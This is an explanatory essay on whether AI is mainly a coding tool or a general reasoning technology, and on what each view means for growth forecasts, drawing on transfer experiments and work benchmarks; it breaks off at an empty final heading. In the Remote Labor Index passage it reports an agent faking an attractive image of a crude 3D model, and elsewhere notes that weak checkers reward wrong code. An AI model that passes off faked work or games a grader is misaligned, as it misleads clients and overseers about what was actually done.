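# Is AI a coding tool or a general reasoning technology, and what does the answer mean for economic forecasts?

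## Two descriptions of the same AI systems

AI systems that work with language have advanced furthest in computer programming, and software developers have adopted them unusually fast. People who study these systems disagree about how to interpret that success. Some describe AI as a coding tool that matters to the economy mainly because it makes software cheaper to produce. Others describe it as a general reasoning technology that can do the thinking part of work in most professions and happened to reach software first. Both groups look at the same products, and often the same test results, but have very different expectations for economic growth and for the jobs of engineers, lawyers and accountants.

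### How the systems work

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the words that came next in the text become more probable. To answer a question, the software picks a next word, adds it to the text and repeats. The training text includes computer programs, and at this stage the model is trained to predict the next word in a Python file in the same way as in a court judgment.

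Later stages of training shape what the model does with that ability. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, distinguishes three of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the form of a good answer from examples. In preference tuning, another model trained to judge answers scores them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an ordinary program scores them, for instance by running a test or comparing the answer with a known value.

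The last method has done much for programming and mathematics. In the procedure *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the training software draws a question, the model writes several candidate answers, and a checker scores each one 1 or 0. The software then updates the model's parameters to make the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. For example, if the question is 17 times 24 and three of the model's eight answers end in 408, those three score 1. Whatever working led to them becomes slightly more likely next time, because the checker scores only the final answer. The checker can also make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer-matching in mathematics simple but brittle, because the checker may miss a correct answer written in an unexpected format. With code, the checker more often makes the opposite mistake of accepting a wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's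 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a wrong program can pass weak tests.

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, write and run code, and correct itself over many steps with little supervision. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) contrasts this with an older design in which engineers give the model a fixed set of functions. A banking agent of the older kind might have one function to read a balance and another to transfer funds, and could do nothing else. A coding agent writes its own tools as it works. The model still only produces text, and the surrounding program executes some of it. Suppose a user reports that the totals in a monthly sales report are wrong. The model writes a command that lists the files, and the program runs it and adds the output to the text from which the model continues. The model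 then writes a correction and a test. If the test fails, the program adds the error message to the text too, and the model tries again.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Labour economists describe a job as a bundle of tasks and a skill as the ability to perform some of them. The bundle can change while the job title stays the same. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) gives the example of a consultant who learns to program and takes on technical work without becoming a software engineer. In the paper's randomised trial of 573 consultants, those who had ChatGPT and training in its use scored higher on data-science tasks than those who had neither, though still below expert data scientists. Afterwards they answered technical questions no better without ChatGPT, so they had taken on new tasks without gaining the knowledge behind them.

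Jobs in the same field can involve very different tasks. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman compares his two spells at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. As a junior staffer he tracked data and drafted memos, and he thinks AI under senior direction could now do 95 percent of that work. As chair he mostly sat in meetings, briefed the President and testified to Congress, which AI cannot do. He does not attribute this difference to having become smarter between the two jobs.

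Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or that researchers observe it doing. If every task counts equally and AI could do eight out of twenty, the occupation's exposure is 40 percent. This figure doesn't show whether any employer will use AI for those eight tasks or what will happen to the worker's other twelve. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, therefore treats estimates of what AI could automate as an upper bound. Furman is even more wary, because he doubts that exposure measures capture work such as running meetings and building coalitions. Staff at the National Economic Council spend much of their day on this work, though on paper they resemble staff at the Council of Economic Advisers, another White House office.

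### The two descriptions

AI is a coding tool if its economic effect comes mainly from making software cheaper to produce. A model that also summarises lawsuits still fits this definition if such uses add little to output. The effect could be large, because almost every industry uses software.

A similar view is common among journalists and programmers. Metz (2026), in *A.I. Isn't Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet*, calls the products "code generators", but adds that they can also operate spreadsheets, calendars and email. Haldar, in *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, argues that programming is a poor guide to other fields because it has clear success and failure and immediate feedback. *Utility Barriers for AI Assistance in Knowledge Work* responds to a friend who asked whether the change programmers are living through will spread to all knowledge work. Its author would be very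 surprised if it did.

AI is a general reasoning technology if it can do the thinking part of work across most professions, with software as the first case. Shumer (2026) makes the boldest version of this claim in *Something big is happening in AI*, writing that AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work" and that what happened to programmers will happen to everyone who works at a screen. Shumer, who runs an AI company, expects this within a few years, but the description does not depend on that timetable, since models could reason well about contracts while law firms still changed slowly. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) supports the same description more modestly, arguing that the best models for software engineering learned from very general data and are often good at many other tasks.

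Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding* falls between the two descriptions. Its author, who has no coding experience, used Anthropic's coding agent to prepare a draft tax filing from bank statements and invoices, and to book theatre tickets. The article proposes replacing the question "is this a coding task?" with "can this be done digitally?" On this argument, AI is general because it can code. Whether that supports or refutes the coding-tool description depends on how one defines "coding" and "general".

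### Three senses of "general"

An AI system can be general in capability (the same model does well in many fields), in use (people apply it in many fields), or in economic effect (it changes output across many industries). Arguments about AI easily shift from one of these meanings to another. Vredenburgh and Wong (2026), in *Will AI replace coders*, object to inferring a model's impact on work from what it can do, and to inferring effects on jobs at large from effects on coding jobs.

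An AI system can have broad capabilities but few users and little economic effect. Soni, Li and colleagues, in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, set out to build one agent for several practical domains from a few general tools, such as code execution, a search engine and a web browser. If such an agent excelled at law, medicine and accounting but a country's regulators barred it from all three, it would have no users or economic effect in those fields there. Adoption can also stay narrow without a ban. Vredenburgh and Wong recall that technology leaders once promoted virtual reality headsets as the next platform for office work, but most companies found them expensive, hard to integrate with existing systems and unclear in their return. The headsets came to be used mainly in a few niches, such as training and design.

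The spell-checker shows the opposite combination, since practically every office uses one, but only for a single narrow function, and no one looks for its effect in growth statistics. A far more capable technology can also have little effect if many people use it but each does little with it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes workplace adoption of AI as "widespread but shallow".

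An AI system can affect much of the economy even if it has few abilities and few users. A model might only be able to write programs, and only software engineers might use it. If it made software cheap enough, a freight company could commission a routing program it couldn't previously afford, a hospital could commission one for its operating theatres, and output would rise in both industries although no one there had used AI. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it, as the electric motor did. A coding tool could qualify through the software it produces, without being able to reason about freight or surgery. So calling AI "general-purpose" is a different claim from saying it can reason generally, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

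### Three hard cases

Most work is easy to classify as coding or not coding. On either description, building a login page is coding and drafting a lawyer's letter with a chatbot is not. The definitions are needed for work that combines coding with other tasks.

An AI agent reconciling a firm's accounts could do all its work on the accounts by writing code. It reads the ledger and the bank statement, writes a script that pairs entries by date and amount, and finds eleven payments without a match. One is from a customer who settled two invoices in a single transfer, less a bank fee. The agent adjusts the script, runs it again, reports the result and deletes the script.

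If writing a script to reconcile payments makes the whole job coding, then nearly everything people do at a computer is coding, and the coding-tool description no longer differs from the general one. The two stay distinct only if writing the script counts as coding and judging an unusual payment counts as accounting. If an accountant dictates the matching rules and the agent only turns them into code, the firm has in effect acquired a small program for almost nothing, which is the kind of gain the coding-tool description covers. If the agent works out the rules itself, that description omits this part of its work. Under the general description, the script is a means, like a calculator, and the whole reconciliation is an accounting task.

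In practice, an AI system can write working code and still do the business task badly. Ivanov and colleagues ran coding agents on business software for a fictional company, where code was "merely the medium for a business objective". One instruction was to order only from American vendors. The agent wrote a working script, but it selected vendors by looking for words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database had a field for the country.

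A mathematical proof can be written in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. The result is code in form, but nobody buys it as software, and it makes no program cheaper. On the coding-tool description, at most the translation into Lean is coding. Someone who holds that description has to concede that finding the argument is mathematics, and so reasoning outside software, perhaps adding that mathematicians are a tiny part of the workforce. On the general description, Lean is notation and none of the work that matters is coding.

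Mathematics matters more here than the number of mathematicians would suggest, because people draw conclusions from it about their own professions. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, opens a lecture on the future of economists with mathematics, where AI tools had just produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A rival reading groups theorems with tested code because a computer can check both. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* describes "pure reasoning tasks" whose answers are easy to verify.

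The last case is a payroll program that must apply a tax rule, such as one that makes a worker resident after a certain number of days in the country. The engineer has to find out whether the day of arrival counts and how the rule treats someone who leaves in June and returns in November. That takes a week with the statute and the tax authority's guidance, after which the code takes ten lines. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* takes up the distinction Fred Brooks drew forty years ago, in his essay *No Silver Bullet*, between accidental and essential complexity. Accidental complexity comes from clumsy tools, and better tools remove it. Essential complexity comes from the difficulty of specifying what the program should do.

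In this example, more of the work counts as coding under the coding-tool description. The product is software and a software engineer's salary pays for it, so the cost of producing the software includes the week spent on the statute as well as the ten lines of code. Under the general description, only the ten lines are coding and the rest is tax work. A model that can do the tax work could advise a taxpayer directly, without a program. A model that can write the ten lines but cannot read the statute would be a weak coding tool, because the program would cost almost as much as before. US labour statistics already reflect this split. AI as Normal Technology points out that they separate programmers, who roughly speaking only carry out a design, from software engineers, who also help decide what to build and are responsible for the result.

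### Why a forecaster has to choose

A task-based growth forecast starts with a list of the tasks that AI makes cheaper and their weight in the economy, and it counts direct savings only on those tasks. In an invented economy with 100 hours of paid work, 3 hours go into producing software and 40 into other analysis, writing and decisions at a computer. Suppose AI saves 30 percent of the time on every task it can do. A forecaster who regards AI as a coding tool counts 3 hours of work and gets a direct saving of 0.9 hours. One who regards it as a general reasoning technology counts 43 hours and gets a saving of 12.9, about fourteen times as much, though both assume the same saving per task. The first forecaster still has to add what businesses such as freight companies and hospitals gain from cheaper software, which depends on how much more software they would buy and what they would do with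 it. The second has to check whether a 30 percent saving measured on programmers also holds for accountants.

Some work is hard to place on that list. The bookkeeper's hours on the reconciliation are among the 40, and the coding-tool forecast includes them only as a benefit of cheap scripts. The week spent on the tax statute is among the 3 if an engineer does the work and among the 40 if an accountant does. A forecaster could therefore count the same accounting saving twice, once as cheaper software and again as automated accounting.

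Published exposure figures do not always separate what a model can do by itself from what it can do with additional software. Tawil cites a well-known estimate by researchers at OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI that GPT-4 could speed up more than half of the tasks of over 46 percent of workers. That figure includes gains from software that already complemented the model or that developers were likely to build.

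## Whether skill at programming carries over to other reasoning

A forecaster who counts accounting, law and other office work among the tasks that AI makes cheaper needs a reason to think that the ability models show in programming exists there too. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Programming calls on planning, on breaking problems into parts and on finding faults, and so does most other professional work.
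2. Training that improves these abilities in code improves them elsewhere.
3. Writing and running code is enough to do most work at a computer, so a good coding agent is a good office agent.

Any of these could be true without the others. A coding agent could do much of an office's work through scripts even if training on code taught it nothing about other fields. Training on code could also teach a model to reason well about contracts, but the model could still be of little use in an office where most work happens in meetings or in programs that a script cannot operate.

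### What programming has in common with other work

Finding a bug resembles other kinds of diagnosis. When a program prints the wrong total, an engineer guesses at a cause, works out what else would be wrong if the guess were right, and looks. An auditor who finds a gap in the accounts does much the same. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, describe long tasks in software engineering and office work in terms of four behaviours: choosing the right next goal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, holding on to the original requirements while working on details, and checking the result. Their example is a review of a company's software subscriptions, which ends in advice on what to renew, renegotiate or cancel. An agent that converts every price to a monthly figure makes the contracts easier to compare, but may hide that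 one annual contract renews automatically next week. Cancelling a cheap, rarely used tool may also break a connection that another tool depends on.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) compares a coding agent's failed attempts with successful attempts at the same tasks. In the failed attempts, the agent had dropped a requirement, tested only the cases its code already handled, broken something that used to work, or checked its result against an assumption it had never verified. An accountant can make the same four kinds of mistake. The agent rarely lacked the programming knowledge it needed. On DeepSWE, a test in which agents add features to existing programs, the median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the checks for the new feature.

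But two jobs can fit one description and still require different abilities. A surgeon and an air traffic controller both plan, monitor and check, but neither could do the other's job. The description leaves out the knowledge of what can go wrong. An agent can check a program by running its tests, but to check a tax return it has to know which missing document would matter. Ritchie and colleagues infer the four behaviours from transcripts of the agent's actions, and do not assume that these behaviours correspond to any mechanism inside the model.

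Freelance work provides evidence for this objection. In programming, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, as one would expect if planning and keeping track are the main difficulty. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success rates were flat or slightly higher for longer freelance projects across design, video, audio, data analysis and other fields. Agents could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. In much of this work, then, success depended on something other than staying on course over a long task.

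A weaker form of the premise holds. Other professions require planning and fault-finding, along with other skills. A lawyer who forgets what the client wanted does bad work however much law she knows. Progress in programming would then remove one obstacle in other professions and leave the rest.

### Training on one field and testing in another

Researchers can test for transfer directly by training a model in one field and measuring it in another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. One version learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The other learned by reinforcement, with a reward only for correct final answers. The table gives the percentage scores before and after training.

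| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

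Both versions learned the mathematics. The version trained by imitation got worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. The version trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table, gaining eleven points in programming and less than three in medicine. The planning score rose about sixfold under both methods. Part of that rise may come from learning to answer such questions in a usable form, since the starting model had not yet had the later stages of training that teach this.

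Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in an index. For each group of tests, they average the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the starting score. They then divide the average for the other field by the average for mathematics and multiply by 100, so any value above zero means some transfer. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on other reasoning tests and 29.3 on tests that need little reasoning. However, the index gives a lot of weight to tests with low starting scores. The planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a gain of 511 percent, while the medicine score rose from 37.6 to 40.2, a gain of 7 percent. The index value for reasoning therefore mostly reflects the planning test, and the individual scores are a better guide.

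The two methods probably differ because reinforcement learning changes the model less. The model trains on solutions it wrote itself, so training can strengthen one way of working while leaving much of the rest intact. Huan and colleagues compared which words each version had become more likely to use. Reinforcement learning had mainly affected connecting words such as "But" and "So", while imitation had affected all sorts of words, many of them irrelevant to the problem. They also tested more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved elsewhere, though gains carried over more in models trained by reinforcement learning.

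This experiment tested transfer from mathematics to code, but the argument from programming needs transfer in the opposite direction, for which the evidence is weaker. *ROSS* (2026) tested both directions by taking models that had already had reinforcement learning in mathematics or in code and training them further on selected parts of their own earlier attempts. Further training in mathematics raised every programming and instruction-following score measured. Further training in code changed mathematics scores little. They fell 1.77 points on the AIME 2025 competition, which is about half a problem out of 30, and rose 1.61 points on AIME 2026 and 2.70 on a third contest.

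Mehta and colleagues ran a larger experiment with code. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of the requested behaviour that worked, so an attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25. In tasks on existing programs, an attempt scored zero if it broke anything that had worked before. After training, the model improved on all six programming benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 31.0 to 43.4 percent on DeepSWE. On SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours, it went from one task in 20 to five in 20. The gains therefore carried over to longer work and to unfamiliar agent software. The benchmark furthest from ordinary programming was Terminal-Bench 3, which includes science, hardware and media tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The model's score there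 rose from 1.4 to 12.1 percent. Mehta and colleagues did not test it on law, medicine or office documents.

The clearest sign that working habits can carry over between fields comes from an experiment that trained a model on office work and tested it on programming. Ritchie and colleagues trained another open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of them in software. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs and changes to real programs, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also reports a smaller gain for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2, from 44.9 to 47.7. After training, the share of attempts in which the model ran formal tests nearly doubled, and its changes to the programs were shorter and closer to the reference solutions.

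If a habit of checking can carry over from spreadsheets to code, the reverse could plausibly happen too, but none of these experiments trained an agent on code and tested it on office work. The office experiment was a single training run without confidence intervals, and Ritchie and colleagues call their explanation of the gain a hypothesis. They and Mehta's team work at Surge AI, which builds training tasks of this kind and so has a commercial interest in showing that small sets of them can produce large gains.

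Some fields benefit very little from training in others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles and tested them across all four. Models trained on logic scored about 97 percent on the logic test, while those trained on mathematics or science scored only about 30 percent. Scores on the puzzle test improved much only with training on puzzles. The researchers suspect this is because the models' original training text contained little logic and few puzzles of this kind. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, gives a similar explanation for why skills transfer well among mathematics, code and science. Models have already learned from a great deal of text on all three, and reinforcement learning mostly draws out that knowledge.

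If that is right, training on code may help a model make better use of the law it has read, without teaching it any more law. Skill at programming should then transfer well to fields with a large public literature, such as contract law or tax, and poorly to work that depends on what people in one company know but have never written down.

The scores of commercial models cannot show how much skill at programming carries over to other reasoning, because laboratories also train the models directly on other fields. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI attributes the model's progress in office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". If a laboratory trains a model on code, tax returns and presentations in the same year, its scores in all three will rise even if no skill carries over.

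If direct training works in each field, AI will become general one field at a time even without transfer from programming, so a forecast of the eventual outcome may not depend on transfer. Transfer does affect the cost and the order in which fields improve. With strong transfer, AI gets better at accounting whenever it gets better at programming, at no extra cost. Without it, someone has to build training tasks for accounting, and the laboratories will start with the fields where they expect to earn most. The number of tasks may not be large, since 363 were enough to change how an agent worked. But each of those tasks needed a program that could grade the result, which is easier to write for some kinds of work than for others.

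### What correlated scores show

Models that do well on programming tests also tend to do well on tests of science, medicine and law, and people often take this correlation as proof of a general ability. Some researchers compress many test results into one number per model. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers did this with several mathematics tests. They gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumed that the probability of a correct answer is

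1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and a model two units above it has an 88 percent chance. If one number per model also predicted the answers to questions from many different fields, that would show that the scores move together.

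A high correlation between models' scores on coding tests and on other tests is good evidence that today's models are general in capability, but poor evidence that making them better at code makes them better at anything else. Newer models have had more training of every sort, including direct training in the fields that the tests cover, which could raise both sets of scores. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more schooling.

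Epoch AI's results also give reason to doubt that the recent gains are broad. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, progress became about two to three times as fast on three of its four measures, all of which lean heavily on programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, though it has only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If that explanation is right, the acceleration was limited to certain kinds of programming tasks even within programming.

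Scores for individual models show similar gaps. In the comparison that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly matches Astra on one test for coding agents, DeepSWE (73.8 against 74.1 percent), but is far behind on another, Terminal-Bench 4 (19.1 against 57.9 percent). The DeepSWE scores also don't reflect most of Astra's improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra gained only 1.4 points on DeepSWE and 0.4 on a life-science benchmark, while its score on scientific work in a terminal rose from 22.4 to 64.6 percent.

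### Mathematics, physics and a very hard exam

Some of the best evidence of breadth comes from previously unsolved problems. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with first row a, b and second row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern with many more terms. Mathematicians have long known how to calculate the determinant quickly even for a large table, but had found no similar shortcut for the permanent. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial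 in the size of the table. Both proofs have versions written for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

No model could have copied this proof from its training text, because none existed before. The result shows that AI can reason about problems other than programming. It is weaker evidence that AI can do accounting, because AI labs train models directly on mathematics and a computer can check a finished proof.

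Physics and engineering are a little further from programming. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The devices are relevant because a circuit has to work when it is built, as well as on paper.

Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects, with 2,500 questions from experts in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, written to be about as hard as exam questions with definite answers can be. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) and reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The model was allowed to use tools, which explains part of the rise. Even so, programming skill alone could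 not plausibly let a model answer most of these questions, and they range far beyond the subjects in which a company could sell software.

Humanity's Last Exam bears little resemblance to a professional's daily work. Each question contains all the relevant information and has one right answer, whereas a tax adviser has to work out what the question is, often from incomplete papers. Models also rank differently on the exam than they do elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, by 97.6 to 87.8 percent, but scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, by 57.2 to 65.0 percent.

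### Coding agents at office work

Researchers who test AI on office and design work already assume that a coding agent can do such work. The Center for AI Safety runs Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, which are coding agents that programmers use. It adds one tool, which lets the agent take screenshots, click and type. The agent works on a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs for drawing, video, sound and documents.

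Two benchmarks measure how good such work is, and their results are very far apart. GDPval, from OpenAI, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one, a sound technician for a touring band has to produce a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. An expert compares the AI's work with a professional's and decides which is better or whether they are equally good. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Vredenburgh and Wong note that GPT-5 came out ahead of the human work about 40 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 50 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives a figure of 84.9 percent for wins and ties together.

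OpenAI's list of scores for GPT-6 Astra does not include GDPval, and the most recent rankings compare models only with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks and fixes the rating of a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which on the usual chess-style scale means it would win about 82 percent of direct comparisons with the DeepSeek model. The rating does not show how often it would beat a competent technician.

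The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, and include the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, the best AI met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety put the best score at 15.8 percent, or about one project in six, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The published ranking has no newer model, although Anthropic has since released two more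 versions of Fable.

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of comparisons on GDPval but completed 6.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks compare AI with a professional, so that standard alone does not explain the gap.

The size of the projects may explain some of the failures, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the Center for AI Safety found that longer projects don't fail more often. Size could matter because a project fails if any essential part of it fails. If a project had ten essential parts and the agent did each one acceptably 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 20 percent of the time.

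The kind of work probably matters more. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, which a coding agent can produce with a script. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in 3D modelling, architecture, animation and audio, where someone has to look at or listen to the result to notice mistakes. Scale AI found that 45.6 percent of the first agents' failures involved amateurish quality and 35.7 percent involved missing or unfinished work, such as a video that stopped short. In some projects, a house's design changed from one view to the next. Newer agents do better but still make mistakes that a client would notice. Fable 5 modelled an engagement ring that looked good at first glance but had flawed prongs around the stone. GPT-5.5, asked to design a bathroom, built a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it.

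The judges also answer slightly different questions. A GDPval expert can prefer tidy work to work that is correct but ugly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that early models scored much better on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs than on plain text, and suggests that layout may have impressed the judges. The Remote Labor Index judges decide whether a client would accept the work, so they can reject it over a missing file, however good the rest looks.

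Neither benchmark is a sample of office work as a whole. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves talking to clients. GDPval supplies the instructions and materials for each task, and the model gets one attempt, without the questions and corrections that a professional and a client would normally exchange. In the invented economy with 40 hours of office work, a forecaster who treated GPT-5.5's GDPval score as the share of those hours that AI can do would count 34 hours. Using the Remote Labor Index instead would give two and a half. Neither score measures a share of working hours, so a forecaster who uses one that way is guessing which benchmark the office resembles.

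The idea that an agent can do most computer work through code is less convincing for work that happens on a screen. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent, the AI judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, almost three times the human figure. The rates differed because a proper inspection requires opening the files in the right programs and looking at them carefully. A judge that cannot inspect a 3D model this way will accept a faked picture of it. The agents doing the projects are also weakest at this kind of visual work.

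Agents are quickly getting better at operating ordinary programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, its score rose from 18.1 to 41.4 percent. If this continues, a coding agent may well become a good office agent. But that would be partly because developers taught it to see and click, which is a different skill from writing code, and its record in programming would not have predicted how soon that would happen.

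Some office work is hard for agents even when they can read everything they need. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files, and the agents have to notice problems that the client overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8 percent of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which does far better than Sonnet 5.5 on most programming tests, passed 4.8 percent. Difficulty using a screen and mouse can't explain much of these results, since agents can use scripts to handle documents and figures well.

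The pass mark partly explains this. An attempt has to earn 95 percent of the available marks, so a return that earned 90 percent would fail. An accountant might still find that return useful if finding and correcting its errors took less time than preparing one from scratch. A forecast of how much time AI saves accountants depends on that comparison, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

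## Whether the real divide is between checkable and open-ended work

According to a third description, AI is strong at checkable work, whose result a computer can grade quickly and reliably, and weaker at open-ended work, whose goal or quality is a matter of judgement. Checkable work can come from different professions. A computer can check whether the balances in a bank reconciliation agree and whether a program has sorted a list correctly. Most coding and mathematics is checkable, but much of engineering isn't, because two designs for a payment system can pass the same tests today and differ greatly in how hard they are to change three years later.

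A forecaster who accepts this has to separate checkable from open-ended work within most professions. In the invented economy with 3 hours of software work and 40 hours of other office work, the forecaster would count only some of the 3 software hours, plus those of the 40 office hours that produce something a computer can grade.

### From attempt to grade to updated model

The way developers train models is a reason to expect a divide between checkable and open-ended work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program grades several attempts at a task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common version subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If three of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the other five score 0, the average is 0.375, so each passing attempt gets +0.625 and each failing one gets −0.375. The training software then adjusts the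 probability of each attempt's words in proportion to these numbers.

If all eight attempts get the same score, the subtraction leaves zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore needs a grader that separates better attempts from worse ones and is practical to run many times.

Suppose the task is instead a memo on whether a furniture maker should open shops in Brazil. The model can write eight memos as easily as eight programs, but no program can grade them. The company can follow only one recommendation, so nobody will learn how the other seven would have turned out. The shops' results will take years to arrive and will also depend on the exchange rate and on competitors. Developers could ask experienced managers to read and grade the memos, but managers are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. If they tend to prefer confident memos, training will make the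 model more confident whether or not its advice improves.

Choosing a research question raises the same difficulty. A program can check whether an experiment ran correctly, but the experiment's value depends on what other researchers make of it. *TastyBench*, which tests whether models can predict which research will prove valuable, approximates that value with citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains new citations. A computer can count citations, but only once they exist, and papers can also gain them by being fashionable.

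A model can still write a good memo. Its training data includes many memos, and some transfer experiments suggest that habits learned on checkable tasks may carry over. But the direct training that has greatly improved models' coding and mathematics is much harder to apply to memos.

### What benchmarks leave out

Epoch AI found faster progress on three of its four measures, but it gives a similar reason for caution about this result. Programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because correctness is easy to verify, and progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify. Epoch AI could not test this because it had no measure of such work.

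Most benchmarks have this selection effect, because a benchmark needs some way to score answers. Reviewers at Terminal-Bench approve a task for its science benchmark only after confirming that it is objectively verifiable. The tasks range from signal processing to theorem proving, but they could hardly include a scientist's decision about what to study next. *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 expert-level life-science problems, is meant to test the judgement calls that isolated questions with clean reference answers miss.

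Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have the same limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), so it is unclear how far the estimate applies to messier work.

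### An experiment with open-ended research

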